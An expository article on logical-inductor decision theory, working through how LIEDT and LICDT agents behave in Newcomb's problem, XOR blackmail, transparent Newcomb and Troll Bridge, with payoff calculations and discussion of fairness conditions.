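Taking the 10 corresponds to two-boxing. It adds 5 to the sum in brackets whatever the prediction, but being expected to take the 5 can add almost 100. Suppose the agent starts out taking the 5 on 98% of rounds, and P_n(A_n = 5) is 0.98. The 5 is then worth (5 + 98)/1000 = 0.103, and the 10, which the agent takes only when exploring, is worth 0.108. The agent learns that the 10 pays more and starts taking it. As the inductor learns this, P_n(A_n = 5) falls to 0.02. Now the 10 is worth 0.012 and the 5 is worth 0.007. The agent's utility has fallen by almost nine-tenths, even though the 10 was worth 0.005 more than the 5 at every stage. Garrabrant notes that such an agent similarly learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that is trying to imitate it.

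### Why the agent's action tells it nothing new

An evidential agent is supposed to one-box because one-boxing is evidence of a favorable prediction. For LIEDT it provides no such evidence, because the prediction is P_n, which the agent has already computed. The agent is still unsure whether it will explore, but the predictor is equally unsure, so finding out reveals nothing about the prediction.

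*Predictable Exploration* traces the problem to how these agents learn. By exploring, an agent learns only what happens when it takes an action unpredictably. To learn that reliable one-boxing yields 9, it would have to one-box on rounds when the predictor expected it to, but the predictor never expects a habitual two-boxer to one-box.

Philosophers have a similar argument, the tickle defence, that an evidential agent with enough self-knowledge would act like a causal one. Suppose the predictor detected whatever inclines the agent to take both boxes. An agent that can feel this inclination (the "tickle") already has all the evidence about the prediction that its action could give it.

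### Ratifiable choices

Richard Jeffrey, who set out evidential decision theory in *The Logic of Decision*, proposed a condition that would bring its advice closer to that of causal theory. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent that knows it will make that choice. One-boxing is not ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, since an agent that is sure it will one-box expects the opaque box to be full and would gain by taking the other box too. Two-boxing is ratifiable, because an agent that is sure it will two-box expects the opaque box to be empty and would only lose money by leaving the transparent one. Demski explains the two-boxing theorem by saying that a logical inductor has so much self-knowledge that the agent has to meet Jeffrey's condition, whether or not its designer wanted that.

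*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. The learners in the paper estimate the reward for each action and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5. If the learner's policy is to one-box with probability p, the opaque box holds 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty. The average reward is 5 + 5p, so the best policy is to one-box every time. But under any given policy, two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing. If the learner's estimates become accurate and its policy converges, it must converge to a ratifiable policy, which here is to two-box every time, for a reward of 5 instead of 10.

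Bell and colleagues also show that a learner that stops exploring can keep one-boxing forever, because it never learns that two-boxing would pay more. In other problems, some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, for example, Death goes to whichever of two cities he predicts the agent will be in, so as soon as the agent leans towards one city, the other looks safer. The only ratifiable policy is to choose at random with equal odds, and a learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't do that.

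A learner can avoid this trap if it compares whole policies. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that ranks each policy by its expected reward under the least favourable hypothesis the agent takes seriously. The boxes held 10 and 1, as in Demski's version. The agent one-boxed when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below. But the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could discover the value of one-boxing by exploring.

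### A perfect predictor

If the predictor simply knows what the agent will do, I(A_n = 1) replaces P_n(A_n = 1) in Demski's formula:

U_n = 10·I(A_n = 1) − I(A_n = 1) = 9·I(A_n = 1).

One-boxing now yields a utility of 9 and two-boxing yields 0, whether or not the agent is exploring. Utility depends only on the action, as in the choice between 5 and 10, so the theorem for such problems applies. Both LIEDT and LICDT come to one-box except when exploring.

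LICDT one-boxes, even though conditioning on exploration was meant to prevent this. The predictor foresees every exploration before deciding whether to fill the box, so the box has been full each time the agent explored into one-boxing and empty each time it explored into two-boxing. LICDT treats this difference as an effect of its action.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a predictor that uses a much more powerful inductor than the agent's and can therefore tell when the agent will explore. The agent then gets the large reward if it explores by taking the 5, but not if it explores by taking the 10. With the payoffs above, the 5 is worth (5 + 100)/1000 = 0.105 and the 10 is worth 0.010. The agent should therefore settle on the 5, although the post says it settles on the 10, apparently by mistake.

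The agents of Oesterheld and colleagues, which test hypotheses and have no exploration rule, also learn to one-box. If an option always pays at least some known amount when the agent takes it, a theorem guarantees that the agent's average reward will be at least that much in the long run. One-boxing meets this condition for the full prize when the predictor is perfect. If the predictor can fail to foresee a test of one-boxing, one-boxing doesn't always pay the full prize, and the theorem no longer guarantees it.

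LIEDT and LICDT's one-boxing also depends on their use of conditional expectations. Demski's later essay *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* considers an agent that doesn't derive its beliefs about what each action would bring from conditional probabilities. The predictor is perfect, and the boxes hold $10 and $1. The agent starts out mostly believing a "physical" hypothesis that its choice doesn't affect the opaque box, so taking both always brings $1 more. Some traders in its market bet on a "logical" hypothesis that one-boxing brings $10 and two-boxing brings $1.

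Suppose the agent is undecided, then one-boxes and finds $10. Because it still mostly believes the physical hypothesis, it concludes that two-boxing would have brought $11. It can never observe that outcome, so nothing corrects the belief, and traders who bet that two-boxing would bring $1 probably lose their money for good. With conditional bets, all bets on two-boxing would lapse once the agent one-boxed. Only predictions about the action it took would count, and those of the logical hypothesis are always right. The essay leaves the formal proof as an open question. If the argument holds, a more faithfully causal agent could keep two-boxing forever against a perfect predictor, and LICDT one-boxes because of how it learns.

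### The law of logical causality

Demski proposed a rule for this behaviour, which he calls the law of logical causality. Under this rule, an agent treats an event, even a past one, as an effect of its action if learning of the event would change the probability it gives to that action. With a perfect predictor, learning that the opaque box is full would make the agent certain that it will one-box, so it treats the contents as an effect of its choice. With an equal predictor, the agent already knows how much is in the box, and this doesn't help it foresee whether it will explore, so it treats the contents as fixed.

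A comment on *Predictable Exploration* explains how exploration leads to this rule. By acting unpredictably, the agent breaks every correlation it can between its action and the rest of the world, then concludes that its action causes whatever remains correlated with it. The commenter points out that this also breaks useful links. For example, a partner can no longer work out by simple reasoning that the agent will cooperate.

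The rule applies equally to evidential and causal agents, and Demski claims that LIEDT and LICDT largely coincide. He has proved this for simple problems such as the choice between 5 and 10, where utility depends only on the action. The calculation for the equal predictor also gives the same answer for both agents.

Demski also conjectures that if either LIEDT or LICDT can settle into a long-run pattern of behaviour with some inductor, the other can settle into the same pattern with some, possibly different, inductor. The conjecture covers problems in which the payoff depends only on the agent's action and on the probabilities its own inductor gives to its actions, and varies continuously with those probabilities. It doesn't cover environments that treat exploration differently from deliberate choice. Even if the conjecture is true, the two agents could settle into different patterns when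 they use the same inductor, or one of them might never settle.

Demski, who posts as "abramdemski", went on to argue that any rational causal agent should agree with an evidential one. The argument assumes, among other things, that when an agent randomises, the randomisation controls what it does. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (abramdemski, 2018), Demski calls this the hardest assumption to accept.

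### A predictor that sometimes foresees exploration

In Demski's summary, both agents one-box when the predictor is perfect and two-box when it is fallible. But some fallible predictors are accurate enough to lead to one-boxing, as a simple example shows. Suppose the predictor foresees each exploration, including which action the agent will take, with probability c, and otherwise predicts the agent's usual action. The opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expects one-boxing and nothing if it expects two-boxing. The transparent box again holds 1.

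The predictor foresees the agent's exploration with probability c. If the agent usually two-boxes, two-boxing pays 0. Exploring into one-boxing pays 10c − 1 on average, because the box is full only if the predictor foresees it. If the agent usually one-boxes, one-boxing pays 9. Exploring into two-boxing pays 10(1 − c) on average, because the box is empty if the predictor foresees it. In both cases, one-boxing pays more on average if c is above 0.1.

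| Chance c of foreseeing exploration | Usual two-boxer: two-boxing / exploring into one-boxing | Usual one-boxer: one-boxing / exploring into two-boxing | Agent settles on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / −1 | 9 / 10 | two boxes |
| 0.05 | 0 / −0.5 | 9 / 9.5 | two boxes |
| 0.2 | 0 / 1 | 9 / 8 | one box |
| 1 | 0 / 9 | 9 / 0 | one box |

So the agent can still learn to one-box when the predictor misses four explorations out of five. LIEDT and LICDT agree here, because the agent's usual action has the same payoff whether it is taken deliberately or as exploration. The threshold is the value of the transparent box divided by that of the full opaque box. With the traditional $1,000 and $1,000,000, it is 0.001.

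The predictor's overall accuracy matters much less. At c = 0 and ε = 0.02, the predictor always expects the usual action and is right on about 99% of rounds. Yudkowsky and Soares give their predictor the same accuracy, yet this agent two-boxes. The difference is explained by the conditions for a standard Newcomb's problem that the statistician Radford Neal lists in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). They require the predictor to be about equally accurate for those who take one box and those who take two. Against a habitual two-boxer, the predictor with c = 0 is right whenever the agent two-boxes and wrong whenever it one-boxes.

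The figure of 0.1 is also implicit in the experiment by Aryal and colleagues, where a predictor with accuracy 0.55 is equivalent to one that follows the agent's policy with probability 0.1 and otherwise tosses a coin. But in that experiment the prediction has to track the agent's policy, while for LIEDT and LICDT it has to track individual explorations. Demski's equal predictor tracks the policy very well but doesn't track individual explorations at all, so LIEDT two-boxes against it, while an agent that chose among policies would one-box.

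### A predictor weaker than the agent

An agent with more computing power than the predictor does no better. This case is called Agent Simulates Predictor. In the original version, for agents that reason by proof, the agent has more time to compute, so it can learn the prediction by running the predictor's program. The predictor can still prove what the agent will do because it can use stronger axioms.

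abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, adapts it to logical inductors. Computing power is all that matters in this version, because an inductor with enough of it learns to trust the results of stronger axioms. The agent runs the inductor for n steps and the predictor runs it for only g(n) steps, where g(n) is less than n. The predictor might fill the opaque box if it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, or it might put in an amount proportional to that probability.

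If g(n) is small enough, the agent can calculate exactly what the predictor will do. Suppose the opaque box holds 10 when full and the other box holds 1. Taking both brings 11 instead of 10 if the agent finds that the opaque box is full, and 1 instead of 0 if it finds that the box is empty, so LIEDT and LICDT two-box either way. The predictor can't follow the agent's calculation, but it can learn from simpler agents of the same kind that they two-box, and it eventually predicts two-boxing every time. The agent correctly foresees an empty box and collects 1, while a reliable one-boxer would have collected 10.

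Extra computing power can make an agent poorer. An agent one-boxes when it is much weaker than its predictor, because the predictor foresees its explorations. If the agent becomes powerful enough to calculate the prediction, it switches to two-boxing and loses most of its income.

An agent that faced the same predictor many times might one-box now so that the predictor would expect it to one-box later. The agents in Demski's set-up have no such motive, because each one cares only about its own round. The proposed fix is for the agent to choose its policy at an early stage of computation, which the predictor can reproduce.

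### Whether two-boxing is a mistake

A defender of LIEDT can say that two-boxing is right when the agent knows the prediction. The agent already knows whether the money is there, and taking both boxes brings 1 more either way. Two-boxing is also right under evidential theory, because the action is no longer evidence of anything the agent doesn't know. Neal supports part of this defence. One of Neal's conditions for a standard Newcomb's problem is that the chooser may know how the predictor works and how accurate it is, but not what it predicted. LIEDT knows the prediction, so it isn't facing the standard problem, and its two-boxing isn't evidence that evidential theory fails on the standard problem.

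The defence works for the choice on a single round, but it doesn't explain the difference in income. The agent gets 0.09 on average, while a reliable one-boxer gets 8.91 in the same environment with the same inductor. The amount in the box is fixed by the time the agent compares its options, but it is small because the predictor can predict how this kind of program chooses.

Defenders of causal decision theory reply that a predictor can be set up to reward any rule, however silly. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the rule of picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet, which does well if a predictor rewards exactly the agents that follow it. Such a predictor rewards a decision procedure, which agents may not be able to choose. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor rewards only a predicted action. This is also true in Demski's formula, which includes only two facts about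 the agent, its action and the probability of that action.

Neal argues that two-boxing is right against any predictor that could be built today. Such a predictor would rely on statistical patterns, for instance in people's histories, and thinking the problem over after the boxes are filled can't affect what those patterns indicated. Neal makes an exception for nearly perfect prediction, which he thinks would require simulating the person's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, someone facing the boxes can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulation whose choice determines what goes in the box, so one-boxing is right even under causal decision theory.

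Neal's argument concerns human choosers and doesn't carry over easily to programs. The predictor in Agent Simulates Predictor is too weak to simulate the agent, but it ends up predicting correctly every time because it has learned how programs of that kind behave. It predicts two-boxing because the program's way of choosing leads to two-boxing, not because of some incidental trait that goes with it. If a designer replaced the program with one that reliably one-boxed, the prediction would change too. On any given round, an agent that knows the prediction can do no better than take both boxes. But the designer chooses the program before the prediction is made, and so does better with one that takes only the opaque box.

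## XOR blackmail: when the agents pay and when they refuse

An evidential agent does well on Newcomb's problem but loses money to XOR blackmail. The older argument against evidential theory relied on the smoking lesion, an imaginary condition that causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential agent gives up smoking to avoid the bad news, although smoking itself does no harm. Benya_Fallenstein (2014) argued in *Exploiting EDT* that this was a poor test for an artificial agent, which would know its own utility function and so would already know whether it liked smoking. XOR blackmail works even on an agent that knows itself well. In the original version, which Soares and Fallenstein published as "Evidential Blackmail", the agent plays the stock market and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent and knows whether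 the scandal is coming asks for $100 million on the same terms as in the termite letter.

A causal agent refuses to pay, so LICDT, which was meant to be causal, should refuse too. But Demski proved that LICDT pays if the predictor is perfect. Demski later found that one exploration rule can make it refuse most of the time, though for a bad reason.

### The problem in numbers

In Demski's version, a disaster strikes on 1% of rounds, in a pattern the agent can't predict. The disaster costs 2, and the blackmailer asks for 1. Let D_n mean that the disaster strikes on round n, and let A_n = 1 mean that the agent pays and A_n = 0 that it refuses. As before, the blackmailer sends a letter exactly when there is either a disaster or a predicted payment, but not both. The agent's utility is

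U_n = −2·I(D_n) − I(A_n = 1),

where the payment counts only on rounds when a letter arrives.

An agent that always pays a perfect predictor gets a letter on the 99% of rounds without a disaster, and loses 1 each time. On the other 1% it gets no letter and loses 2. Its average loss is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01. An agent that always refuses gets a letter only when the disaster strikes and never pays, so its average loss is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. Disasters are equally common for both agents, so the difference of 0.99 is entirely payments to the blackmailer. The letter can even help the refuser, because, as Yudkowsky points out in *Termite dilemma*, a wiki entry on the problem, it is a free and valuable warning that the building has termites.

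### A letter that depends on the reply

The prediction has to be about whether the agent would pay on receiving the letter, not whether it actually pays. Otherwise the problem can be contradictory. Suppose the blackmailer's rule referred to actual payments, and the agent pays whenever it gets a letter and only then. On a disaster round, if a letter arrives, the agent pays, so the blackmailer should not have sent it. If no letter arrives, the agent doesn't pay, so the blackmailer should have sent one. On a round without a disaster, the rule allows both a letter followed by a payment and no letter with no payment.

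abramdemski gets rid of the circularity with a simulated agent. The simulated agent's deductive process always contains a sentence reporting the letter, whether or not a real letter goes out. The predictor looks at the simulated agent's reply, checks whether the disaster will strike, and only then decides whether to send the letter. If a letter goes out, the real agent runs the same program on the same information and gives the same reply. If none goes out, the simulated agent has still replied, but to a letter that makes a false claim.

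### Why LICDT pays

When LICDT receives the letter, it compares its expected utility given that it explores and pays with that given that it explores and refuses. Because the predictor is perfect, an agent that has the letter and pays while exploring faces no disaster and loses 1, while one that refuses while exploring has been struck by the disaster and loses 2. The inductor learns to predict both values accurately, so from some round on, the agent pays whenever it isn't exploring. LIEDT pays for the same reason, since the two values are the same for deliberate choices as for exploration.

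Unlike a textbook causal agent, LICDT pays. The textbook agent refuses because it works from a diagram of what causes what, and in Yudkowsky and Soares's version the termites come before the decision to pay. LICDT has no such diagram, only the record of what happened when it explored, in which every refusal came with a disaster.

Conditioning on exploration was supposed to work like a randomised trial, and it would if the agent used every round. Suppose the simulated agent decides by a fair coin toss on 100,000 rounds, and the predictor foresees how the coin will land. The agent pays on about 50,000 rounds and refuses on about 50,000, with about 500 disasters in each group. The disaster rate is 1% either way, which correctly shows that the action has no effect on it. But the agent looks only at the rounds with a letter, which are the 49,500 on which it paid and there was no disaster, and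 the 500 on which it refused and there was one. In those rounds, paying appears to prevent the disaster. Similarly, a randomised trial of a useless drug would make it look like a perfect cure if the trial kept only the records of treated patients who recovered and untreated patients who died.

LICDT's mistake therefore comes from combining exploration with an observation that depends on how the exploration will turn out. If the agent ignored the letter when comparing the two replies, it would find an average loss of 1.01 for paying and 0.02 for refusing, and would refuse. Under the law of logical causality, the agent treats the disaster as an effect of refusing, because once it has the letter, it could infer from news of the disaster what it is going to do.

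Self-knowledge made LIEDT act like a causal agent in Newcomb's problem with an equal predictor, but here it doesn't help the agent refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential agent pays even if it has perfect self-knowledge and already expects to pay. It bases its decision on what refusing would indicate, which with a perfect predictor is still termites. They argue that the only way to stop such an agent from paying is to reduce its probability of paying to zero, so that it can't consider paying.

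Demski had reached much the same conclusion in comments on Fallenstein's post, beginning with a version of the tickle defence. An agent that knows it is the paying type should infer that the researcher predicted payment. Refusing would then no longer be evidence of a scandal, so the agent should refuse, but that means it isn't the paying type. Demski then considered an agent that uses the chicken rule for proofs. This agent can't be sure that it will pay, because it doesn't know whether the rule will apply. It does know that the researcher's prediction will be right, so its action is still evidence about the scandal, and it pays.

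Demski noted that an evidential agent that knew of the researcher's scheme beforehand would send the researcher's emails straight to its spam folder. In the numbers above, blocking the letters would cut a payer's average loss from 1.01 to 0.02, so it should be willing to pay up to 0.99 a round for a filter. Fallenstein compared this to a causal agent that, before facing Newcomb's problem, would gladly buy a potion that left it unable to lift more than one box.

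Demski thinks the usual verdicts often depend on giving causal and evidential decision theory different problems, and doesn't conclude that LICDT is simply a botched causal theory. Causal agents get a network of physical causes. Evidential agents get a correlation between their action and the prediction, with no explanation of how they could work it out from the physical facts. An agent that knows its own source code can't run it to see what the predictor will find, because the program would have to run itself and would never finish. The correlation is logical, and any verdict about it assumes some way of handling logical uncertainty. LIEDT and LICDT handle it with the same inductor and both learn from exploration, which is why they agree more than the textbook theories do.

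### A blackmailer who makes mistakes

Demski states that both agents refuse when the blackmailer is fallible, but gives no proof. Yudkowsky and Soares assume an infallible predictor and say that replacing it with a fallible one is a trivial exercise. For agents that learn by exploring, whether they refuse depends on what kind of mistakes the blackmailer makes and how many.

Let r_pay be the probability of disaster given the letter and a payment, and r_refuse the probability given the letter and a refusal. The expected utilities are then:

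- for paying, −1 − 2·r_pay
- for refusing, −2·r_refuse

Paying looks better only if 2·r_refuse exceeds 1 + 2·r_pay, which means r_refuse − r_pay must exceed one half. Given the letter, the probability of disaster must be more than 50 percentage points higher if the agent refuses than if it pays. In general, the difference must exceed the payment divided by the cost of the disaster.

A blackmailer who predicts with the agent's own inductor falls well short of this. As in Newcomb's problem, the agent learns nothing new about the prediction from its own action, so, given the letter, the action is no evidence about the disaster either. The two probabilities are therefore equal, and both agents refuse because paying would only lose them money. Demski's claim is right for this blackmailer.

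That isn't right for every blackmailer who sometimes errs. Suppose the blackmailer foresees every reply, including exploratory ones, but then makes a random mistake on 1% of rounds. A letter and a refusal occur together if the disaster struck and the prediction was right, with probability 0.01 × 0.99, or if there was no disaster and the prediction was wrong, with probability 0.99 × 0.01. These probabilities are equal, so r_refuse is one half. Since r_pay is about 0.0001, the difference falls just short of one half and the agent refuses. If the blackmailer is right 99.5% of the time, r_refuse rises to about 0.67 and the agent pays.

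The accuracy the agent requires of the blackmailer's predictions before it pays depends heavily on the stakes. In the scandal case, the blackmailer asks for two-thirds of the possible loss and the scandal has a probability of only 0.4%, so the same calculation gives a required accuracy of about 99.8%. In the termite case, the payment is a thousandth of the damage, and if the chance of termites is 1%, the required accuracy is only slightly more than 51%.

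The predictor from the Newcomb calculation, who foresees each exploration with probability c and otherwise expects the agent's usual action, leads to a stranger result. Take c = 0.2 and Demski's original stakes:

- If the agent usually refuses, a letter followed by a refusal always means disaster, a loss of 2. When the agent gets a letter and explores into paying, the blackmailer has usually foreseen the payment and there is no disaster. The average loss is about 1.08, so paying looks better.
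- If the agent usually pays, a letter followed by a payment means no disaster, a loss of 1. When the agent gets a letter and explores into refusing, the blackmailer has usually failed to foresee it, and again there is no disaster. The average loss is about 0.005, so refusing looks better.

The agent keeps refusing only if c is below 0.01, the disaster rate, and keeps paying only if c is above 0.99, so neither habit lasts for values in between. In Newcomb's problem, the same predictor with c = 0.2 was accurate enough for the agent to settle on one box. The difference again comes from the filter. Disasters are rare, so most letters that reach an exploring agent arrive on rounds without a disaster, whatever the agent's habit.

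### Refusing because it expects to pay

These calculations treat exploration as an occasional interruption. But under the probabilistic chicken rule, the agent must refuse whenever it is more than 1 − ε sure that it will pay. Demski later noticed that this rule can reverse the outcome if the predictor is perfect and disasters are much rarer than ε.

Suppose the simulated agent pays on at least a fraction ε of rounds. Nearly all of those rounds are free of disaster, so the blackmailer sends a letter and the real agent pays. The real agent refuses a letter only on disaster rounds, which are far rarer, so almost every letter leads to a payment. The inductor learns this, and on seeing a letter it assigns paying a probability above 1 − ε. The chicken rule then makes the agent refuse, which contradicts the supposition. So the simulated agent must pay on less than a fraction ε of rounds. On most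 rounds the blackmailer predicts a refusal and sends nothing.

A rough calculation gives the balance point. Let δ be the disaster rate and x the share of rounds on which the simulated agent would pay, and assume that disasters strike independently of its reply. A letter and a payment occur together on a share x(1 − δ) of rounds, and a letter and a refusal on a share (1 − x)δ. If the inductor's probability of paying, given a letter, is above 1 − ε, the rule makes the agent refuse and x falls. If it is lower, the agent follows its utility estimates and pays, and x rises. The balance is where the probability equals 1 − ε:

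x(1 − δ) / [(1 − x)δ] = (1 − ε)/ε,

so the odds that the agent would pay are

x/(1 − x) = [(1 − ε)/ε] · [δ/(1 − δ)].

This is an illustration and not a theorem, since it assumes that the frequencies settle down. It gives these values, with the disaster again costing 2 and the payment 1:

| ε | Disaster rate δ | Share of rounds on which the agent would pay | Average loss | Average loss of a steady refuser |
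|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.2% | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 33% | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | 0.515 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 91% | 0.92 | 0.02 |

With Demski's original disaster rate of 1%, the agent would still pay on half of all rounds if ε were also 1%. The argument that payments stay below a share ε of rounds works only if the disaster is rarer than roughly ε², which at a disaster rate of 1% would require an ε of about 9%. The usual reason for wanting a small ε is that exploration wastes utility, but here a smaller ε makes the agent pay more often. As ε falls towards zero with the disaster rate fixed, the agent comes to pay on nearly every round.

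A well-calibrated inductor can assign 95% probability to paying even though the agent nearly always refuses, because nearly all the refusals are responses to letters that are never sent. Over a million rounds with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.0001, about 2,000 real letters arrive. The agent pays on about 1,900 of them and refuses on about 100, so 95% is the right figure for real letters. On the other 998,000 rounds, the simulated agent reads an unsent letter, takes it for a real one, becomes nearly certain that it will pay, and refuses under the rule.

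Demski's payment theorem still holds, because it covers only the rounds on which the agent isn't exploring. In this example the chicken rule applies on 99.8% of simulated rounds, and on the rest the agent still prefers to pay. Demski calls the reason for refusing "bonkers". The agent's reasoning doesn't take into account that paying does not prevent disasters.

The same mechanism costs the agent money when the predictor offers a prize. In one transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes, and a perfect predictor fills the large one only if the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. The agent therefore one-boxes every time it sees a full box. If it saw full boxes infinitely often, its probability of one-boxing on seeing one would approach 1 and pass the ceiling of 1 − ε, and the rule would then make it take both boxes. So it sees a full box only finitely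 many times, and after that the large box is always empty. In XOR blackmail, disasters keep producing letters that the agent refuses, which holds the probability at the ceiling. The transparent problem has no equivalent of these letters, and the share of rounds on which the agent would one-box on seeing a full box falls to zero. Demski thinks the chicken rule is a bad choice against perfect predictors, especially those interested in what the agent does after a particular observation, and that other exploration rules do only a little better.

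An agent that chose its policy before the letter arrived would refuse for a good reason, because it would compare 1.01 with 0.02. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* describes a learner that makes this kind of comparison over repeated rounds. In its model of the problem, the chance of a letter depends on the predicted policy. With termites in 1% of houses, a payer gets a letter with probability 0.99 and a refuser with probability 0.01. The model treats any departure from the predicted policy as a logical contradiction and gives it no weight, so the learner never expects to gain by fooling the predictor. If termite damage counts as a loss of 1 and the payment as 0.001, paying has an expected loss of 0.01099 and refusing 0.01. If the learner has this model among its hypotheses and does nearly as well in the long run as the model's best policy, it must come to refuse.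 LICDT has access to the same facts about letters and disasters, but it takes the letter as given before comparing its options, so it ignores the chance of getting one.

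## Predictors that observe or punish exploration

An agent that learns by exploring assumes that an action has the same consequences whether the agent chooses it or takes it to explore. A predictor can break this assumption by punishing exploration directly, or by checking what the agent would do in a situation where its exploration rule is certain to trigger exploration. LIEDT and LICDT behave differently in environments with such predictors. These environments also raise the question of whether an agent that fails in them has made a mistake.

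### What makes a decision problem fair

Demski proposed a definition of fairness that excludes environments of this kind. A decision problem, on this definition, is a rule that takes an agent and a step number n and returns a payoff. To test whether a problem is fair, take two agents A and B whose probabilities for each action settle down to the same limits. The problem is fair if two conditions hold for every action a:

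- The expected utilities E_n(U_n | A_n = a) also settle down, and to the same limits for both agents.
- These limits stay the same when the expectation is conditional on exploration as well, as in E_n(U_n | A_n = a and S_n).

The first condition lets the environment respond to what an agent does and how likely it is to do it, but not to how it reaches its decision. Newcomb's problem with an equal predictor meets this condition, because one-boxing is worth 10P − 1 to any agent that one-boxes with probability P. A predictor that rewards only agents who choose in alphabetical order violates it, because it could pay two agents differently even if they take the same actions with the same probabilities.

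The second condition requires the environment to respond to exploration and deliberate choice in the same way, so in a fair problem the estimates of LIEDT and LICDT agree in the limit.

Demski calls a fair problem continuous if a small change in the action probabilities changes the expected utilities only slightly. Every continuous fair problem has an equilibrium, a mix of actions that is a best response to the utilities it produces. If LIEDT or LICDT settles on a mix of actions in such a problem, that mix is an equilibrium. The problem with the blackmailer who foresees one exploration in five is not continuous. The utilities jump when the agent's usual action changes, so the agent doesn't stick with either paying or refusing.

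Demski did not expect this definition to be particularly good. It uses the inductor's own action probabilities, so whether a problem counts as fair can depend on the inductor. Demski also wanted agents to cope with some unfair environments, but thought that allowing all of them would let an environment punish one decision theory in particular.

### Transparent Newcomb

In transparent Newcomb, the payoff depends on what the agent would do after an observation it may never make. Both boxes are see-through, and the small one holds 1. A perfect predictor, using a simulated agent as in XOR blackmail, puts 10 in the large box only if the agent would take that box alone after seeing that it is full. An agent that would reliably one-box gets 10 every round.

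An agent using the probabilistic chicken rule can get only finitely many full boxes. It one-boxes whenever the box is full, and the deductive process reports when that happens, so a trader can buy shares in "the agent one-boxes" on those rounds without ever losing. If there were infinitely many such rounds, the price on them would approach $1. The agent's confidence in one-boxing would then pass the rule's ceiling of 1 − ε, and the rule would make it take both boxes. After the last full box, the agent gets about 1 a round.

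This argument applies whichever action the agent prefers, so even an agent that wanted to one-box would lose the prize. An agent with no exploration rule may do no better, because if it takes the full box as given, it can work out that both boxes together hold 11 and the large one only 10. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* therefore groups transparent Newcomb with XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging as problems that require updateless reasoning.

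How an agent using the S_n rule behaves here is unsettled. Demski says that other exploration rules do a little better, but does not analyse this one. An informal argument, which is not a proof, gives some reason to expect the same failure. Suppose that there are infinitely many full boxes, and that the inductor prices S_n after the agent has seen the box. The inductor learns that one-boxing follows every full box, even on exploration steps. Two-boxing is then the least expected action, so the rule would make the agent two-box whenever S_n was true, and the predictor would leave the box empty on those rounds. The box would therefore be full only when S_n was false. But S_n is false only when its price is at least ε, so a trader could sell it on every full-box round and never have to pay out. A logical inductor does not allow this, which contradicts the supposition that there are infinitely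 many full boxes.

Tossing an outside coin before the agent sees the boxes would avoid this trap. The predictor could fill the box on every round when the coin did not select two-boxing. But the agent would still never take both boxes while seeing that the box was full, so it would never learn the payoff from experience. If it estimated that payoff at more than 10, it would choose to two-box, and the predictor would stop filling the box.

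### Troll Bridge and bad early beliefs

Troll Bridge breaks the second fairness condition. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll underneath blows it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the logical-inductor version, exploration counts as a bad reason. *Passing Troll Bridge* sets the payoffs at 0.5 for staying, 1 for crossing by choice, and 0 for crossing because the exploration rule is active.

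LICDT can't learn to cross. It judges crossing by what happened when it crossed to explore, and the bridge blew up every time.

LIEDT's estimate of the value of crossing depends on which action it usually chooses. If ε is 2% and it usually chooses to cross, it crosses by choice on 98% of rounds, crosses to explore on 1%, and stays to explore on 1%. It then values crossing at 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99, and keeps crossing. But if its early beliefs put the value of crossing at 0.3, it stays by choice and crosses only to explore. Each of those crossings pays 0, so its estimate falls towards 0. Experience seems to confirm the early belief, although a deliberate crossing would have paid 1. This agent averages 0.495 a round, while the habitual crosser averages 0.985.

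In the results so far, LIEDT's success depends on its initial beliefs. Demski's full account of the problem, *Troll Bridge* (2019), which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a worse failure in which an agent that reasons logically about itself comes to refuse to cross the bridge even if it starts with good beliefs.

### The argument from Löb's theorem

The argument uses Löb's theorem, which also produced the bad proof in the choice between 5 and 10. The theorem says that if a theory such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it can prove φ. So even a sound theory can prove this if-then statement only for sentences that it proves anyway. For example, a consistent theory can't prove "0 = 1", so it can't prove "if '0 = 1' is provable, then 0 = 1" either. That means it can't prove that "0 = 1" is unprovable, which would amount to proving its own consistency.

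Demski begins with an agent that uses only proofs. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent gets utility 10 for crossing safely, 0 for staying, and −10 if the bridge blows up. It looks for proofs of the form "if I take this action, I get this utility", and takes the action with the highest utility it can prove. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

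1. Suppose that C is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing pays at least 0. Since C is also provable, crossing would have two different payoffs, so the theory proves that the agent does not cross.
3. The theory can also check the agent's program and prove that it does cross. The theory is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
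5. So if C is provable, C is true. The theory can carry out this whole argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves C.

The agent finds the proof and does not cross. Demski's text omits the third step, which readers supplied in the comments. It also applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which another reader pointed out is not valid in general. The order of steps given here avoids this problem by discharging both assumptions before applying the theorem.

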